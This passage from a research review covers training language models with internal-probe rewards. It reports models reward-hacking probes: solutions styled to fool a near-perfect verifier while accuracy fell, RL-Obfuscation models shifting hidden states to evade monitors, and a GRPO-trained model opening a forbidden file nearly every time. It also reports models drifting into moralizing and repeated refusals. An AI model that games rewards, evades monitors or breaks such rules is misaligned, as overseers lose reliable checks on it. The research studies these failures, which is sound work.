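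Chance alone doesn't explain the difference between LRS's 69 repairs and 31 breakages, but Li and colleagues used different settings for each benchmark. The models and tasks also differ between the studies. Corrections may be able to help more with competition mathematics than with medical questions that depend on remembered facts, and the same steering strength had opposite effects on the two models that Yuan and colleagues tested. Running LRS on Liu's questions, with all settings fixed in advance, would help separate the effect of the method from that of the test.

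All of these interventions leave the model's weights unchanged. Yuan and colleagues did not test training a model on the probe's signal, but they suggest that a model may have to learn to act on its own error signals before those signals can improve its reasoning.

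## Internal states used as the training reward

Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model has to learn to act on its own error signals. One way to teach it is to use those signals as the reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, did this for factual mistakes in long answers. Their method, *reinforcement learning from feature rewards* (RLFR), changes the model's weights, as RLVR does, but most of the reward comes from probes. The trained model can also run with the probes on, so that it corrects itself while writing.

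### Maintain, retract or correct

The model is Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. The prompts ask for detailed answers on subjects such as biography, medicine and law, and a typical answer contains about 64 checkable claims. The method works as follows:

1. Gemma writes an answer. One probe marks where each claim begins and ends, and a second estimates the chance that the claim is false.
2. If that estimate is at least 0.7, the model sees the claim again in a separate context. It chooses to maintain the claim, retract it or correct it, and writes a short passage that does so.
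3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the passage. A third probe grades corrections from the copy's hidden states, and a fourth grades retractions.
4. The model writes 32 such passages for each flagged claim, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely, much as in GRPO.

In one answer, the model wrote that the baseball player Babe Ruth had won the World Series 12 times, sometimes as a coach. It then added "actually, let me check that" and changed the number to seven, all as a player.

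To train the probes, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro check about five million claims by web search and grade about 660,000 of the original Gemma's corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fully succeeded, compared with 69% of the retractions, so a model that earned the same for either would soon learn to retract everything. The reward therefore favors corrections:

$$R_{\text{correct}} = \mathrm{clip}(p_{\text{fixed}}), \qquad R_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\;\mathrm{clip}(p_{\text{retracted}} - \lambda).$$

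The two $p$ values are the probes' estimated chances of success, and clip limits a number to the range 0.1 to 0.95. The penalty $\lambda$ rises whenever retractions exceed 40% of the total. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a retraction that the probe rates at 0.9 receives a reward of 0.52, so a correction receives a higher reward only if its estimated chance of success is above 52%. Maintaining a claim receives no reward. The frozen Gemma also judges in words whether each passage is readable and specific, and a poor verdict lowers the reward.

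### Where the 58% comes from

On 999 test prompts, the complete system reduced false claims by 58%. The table shows the average number of false claims per answer, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction, as a share of the original number |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, without corrections | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35% |
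| After counting the claims that the corrections resolve | 7.4 | 13% |

The largest reduction in errors comes from the model making fewer false claims after a correction appears in the text. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web article about the paper, explains that later claims would have built on the uncorrected error, and that the model may also become more careful in general.

Much of the reduction in false claims doesn't require training. With the same probes and inserted corrections, the original Gemma made about 31% fewer false claims. The trained model made 56.6% fewer with one passage per flagged claim, so training accounts for about 26 points. Best-of-N added only 1.4 points. It samples 32 passages, finds the most common choice among them, and keeps the highest-scoring passage with that choice.

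Best-of-N helped the untrained model much more than the trained one. With a single passage, the untrained model resolved 17% of the caught false claims, and sampling 256 passages raised that to 34%. When Gemma graded the same passages in words, the share was only 22%. The trained model resolved over half of the caught claims with a single passage, so training seems to have taught it most of what selection could add.

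The probe that judges claims has an AUROC of 0.94 when Gemini marks the claims. In use, it depends on the first probe to find them. With corrections inserted, 85% of the flagged claims were false, and the system caught 56% of all false claims.

Training also made the model more likely to abandon true claims. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model maintained it about 38% of the time. The trained model almost never did, which is unsurprising because maintaining a claim earned no reward. The system resolved about 3.1 false claims per answer but wrongly changed 0.9 true ones. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction disrupted the rest of the answer. In one, the model denied knowing the court case it had been asked about, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it said.

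Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so any mistakes it makes consistently would not show up in the 58% figure. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

They put the cost of grading with the probes at $3,818 for the first 300 training steps. Gemini would have cost at least $344,064 at $35 per thousand web searches, about 90 times as much per graded passage. This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels for the probes. Grading 660,000 passages to produce those labels would cost about $23,000 at the same price, which lowers the saving on a first training run to about 13-fold, before counting the checks on the original claims. The saving grows if developers reuse the probes.

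All of this concerns factual claims rather than steps of a derivation. Anyone can look up Babe Ruth's titles without reading the rest of the answer, but whether 47 is the right total in the shopping problem depends on the steps before it. Correcting 6 × 5 = 35 also means redoing every step that used the 35. Retracting a claim can improve a biography, but a calculation can't continue without a number that later steps need. RLFR is therefore only indirect evidence that probes could reward valid reasoning. The training left accuracy on mathematics almost unchanged, going from 72.3% to 73.0% on GSM8K and from 23.3% to 23.0% on MATH.

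### How training can spoil a probe

A probe learns from hidden states that a model produces before training. If the probe's score becomes the reward, the model can raise it in two ways, which Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate mathematically. Suppose the probe reads the model in training, which has weights $\theta$, and gives a text $\tau$ the score $s_\theta(\tau)$. In simplified form, the direction that raises the average score is

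$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[s_\theta(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\big[s_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, s_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The first term makes high-scoring texts more likely. The second term changes the hidden states the model computes for the same text, much as steering does, so a wrong solution can score higher even if its wording stays the same.

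Software can remove the second term by treating the score as a plain number, as it does with an ordinary reward. But the hidden states still shift as the weights change. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) found that models can learn to alter their hidden states to evade a probe even when no gradient passes through the probe. They were less successful against monitors that combine readings from all the generated tokens.

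When the probes read a frozen copy of the model, the model being trained can raise its score only by writing something different, because the copy's weights never change and a given text always gets the same score. In RLFR, the probes also remained usable on the trained model. The system resolved 55% of caught false claims whether the probes chose among the trained model's passages by reading its own hidden states or the frozen copy's.

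But a frozen copy can't ensure that the different text is better. The model can still find wrong answers that the probe scores too highly, the same problem Gao and colleagues measured in reward models that read text.

### A near-perfect probe as the only reward

In a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) first trained a half-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The training relied on a fixed check of the model's answers. A logistic regression probe on the hidden state at the end of the reasoning then separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose among 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

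They then continued training with the probe's score as the only reward.

| Training step | Average probe score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 30 | 0.55 | 53% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% |

Accuracy fell by 25 points while the probe became almost certain that every solution was right. A second run, which started from the model as it was before training on the fixed check, failed even sooner. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven markers of orderly reasoning, such as "step by step" and "therefore", in the solutions. After ordinary training, 15% of solutions contained at least three markers, and those solutions were more often right. After the second run's training on the probe, every solution contained at least three, and the markers no longer predicted correctness. Asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, for example, the model answered (62 − 58)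 × (89 − 68), which is 84.

In each round, the software replaced the copy that the probe read with the latest version of the model, so the copy was not truly frozen. A fixed copy might have slowed the collapse but probably would not have prevented it, because the model was exploiting a link between style and correctness that the probe had already learned.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also propose a safe use for the probe, as a *baseline*. Their training algorithm normally compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the others. The proposal replaces that average with the average probe score $v_j$ of the others:

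$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} v_j ,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward from the fixed check and $G$ the number of attempts. Suppose a wrong attempt fools the probe into a score of 0.99, while the other three attempts score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Its advantage is 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, and would be the same if the probe had given it 0.01. An attempt therefore gains nothing by fooling the probe. This is a mathematical argument, and they did not run the experiment. A poor probe could still make the updates noisier.

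They also tested two compromises. In the first, the reward was the fixed check's score multiplied by the probe's, so a wrong answer could receive at most 0.1. In the second, the probe selected four of every eight attempts for training, and the fixed check supplied the reward. Training did not collapse in either case, but the probe added little when an exact check was available. Accuracy on the first answer was 61.1% with the first method and 59.8% with the second, compared with 58.3% for the fixed check alone, and neither difference was statistically clear.

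The project also reports that steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect at first but began to affect accuracy after the model trained on it. At one steering strength, accuracy was 8 points higher than with a random direction. Most of that gap came from the random direction, which lowered accuracy from about 24% to 17%, while the probe's direction raised it by less than 2 points. With only 97 test cases, this is weak evidence that the direction had gained any control over correctness.

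The collapse is far too large to be noise, but it comes from one very small model on one puzzle. RLFR had several protections that this experiment lacked. Its probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of failed corrections, many of which presumably sounded as confident as the successful ones, and a second judge checked each passage for substance.

### Adding internal signals to a fixed check

A 2026 forum post reports a more hopeful result. Its author trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward for correct answers and for activating ten SAE features that were more active in right solutions than in wrong ones, and a penalty for activating ten that showed the opposite pattern. GSM8K accuracy rose from 64% to 83%, but most of that gain may come from rewarding correct answers. In a smaller controlled test on 100 questions, accuracy reached 74% with the answer reward alone and 76% with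 the feature terms added. The run that reached 83% made no progress until the author tripled the learning rate, and the post gives no result for the answer reward alone at that rate. Accuracy on MATH-500 stayed near its starting level. The post therefore shows that accuracy can improve when training includes such a reward, but not how much the features contributed.

Other methods use hidden states to decide which parts of an attempt deserve credit. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) compares right and wrong attempts in the same GRPO group, one stretch of text at a time. It compares their hidden states using the *Wasserstein distance*, roughly the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. The method needs only the final-answer labels that RLVR already has. It treats a large distance as a signal of where the reasoning went wrong, but a large distance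 could also mean that the two attempts took different, equally valid approaches.

*Right Makes Might* (2026) adds a training term that makes the hidden states of correct attempts more alike at one chosen token. The term changes hidden states directly and applies only to correct attempts, so a wrong attempt can't be rewarded for resembling them. Attempts that reach the right answer through a mistake still count as correct.

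### Penalizing a forbidden shortcut

Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tested internal scores on an error that the final answer doesn't reveal: opening a forbidden file. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model played a version of Countdown in which it read the numbers from one file and the prompt gave only a range for the target. A second file contained the exact target, but the model was instructed not to open it. The reward depended only on solving the puzzle in few attempts, so a model that opened the second file could still earn the full reward.

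The researchers took a direction that separates forbidden actions from permitted ones and recorded the highest score along it in each attempt. They expressed this score $s_i$ in standard deviations from the group's average and subtracted it from the reward:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda s_i , \qquad \lambda \le 0.4 .$$

At full strength, an attempt that peeks, solves the puzzle at once and scores one standard deviation above average gets a reward of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. An honest attempt that needs two tries and scores one standard deviation below average gets 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. The researchers then tested the trained models on chess puzzles, again with a forbidden file containing the solution, without training them on chess.

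| Training on Countdown | Peeks, Countdown | Solves honestly, Countdown | Peeks, chess | Solves honestly, chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 15% | | 30% | 26% |
| GRPO | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| GRPO with a score from the model's own states | near 0% | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| GRPO with a score from a frozen model | near 0% | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 71% |

A random direction did not stop the peeking. Dropping the attempts in which the model peeked stopped it in only one of three runs, perhaps because a dropped attempt gives the model no reason to avoid peeking. Opening a file is easy to detect, so an obvious alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty whenever it happens, but the researchers do not report testing this. "Honest" has a narrow meaning here, because the target was always the lowest number in the range and the model could learn this pattern instead of peeking.

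The advantage shown by the 71% on chess may come from using a more capable scorer rather than from freezing it. The paper describes the frozen scorer as Qwen3.6-35B, a larger model than the one in training.

After training in which gradients could pass through the score, the original probe's accuracy at recognizing forbidden actions had fallen from 98% to 57%, close to guessing. In the other versions, it was still 87% to 90%. Newly trained probes reached 97% to 98% in every version, so the information was still present but had moved to a different direction.

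Fel and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained two chat models to avoid harmful answers. When gradients passed through the probe, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to about 0.6 within 50 updates. After 400 updates, it was 0.30 for one model, so the probe usually scored harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. Blocking the gradients kept AUROC at about 0.85 whether the probe read the model being trained or a frozen copy, so freezing added little over these short runs.

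Even with the frozen scorer, the answers stopped being useful in longer runs. The models drifted into moralizing and repeated refusals, which the scorer rated as harmless.
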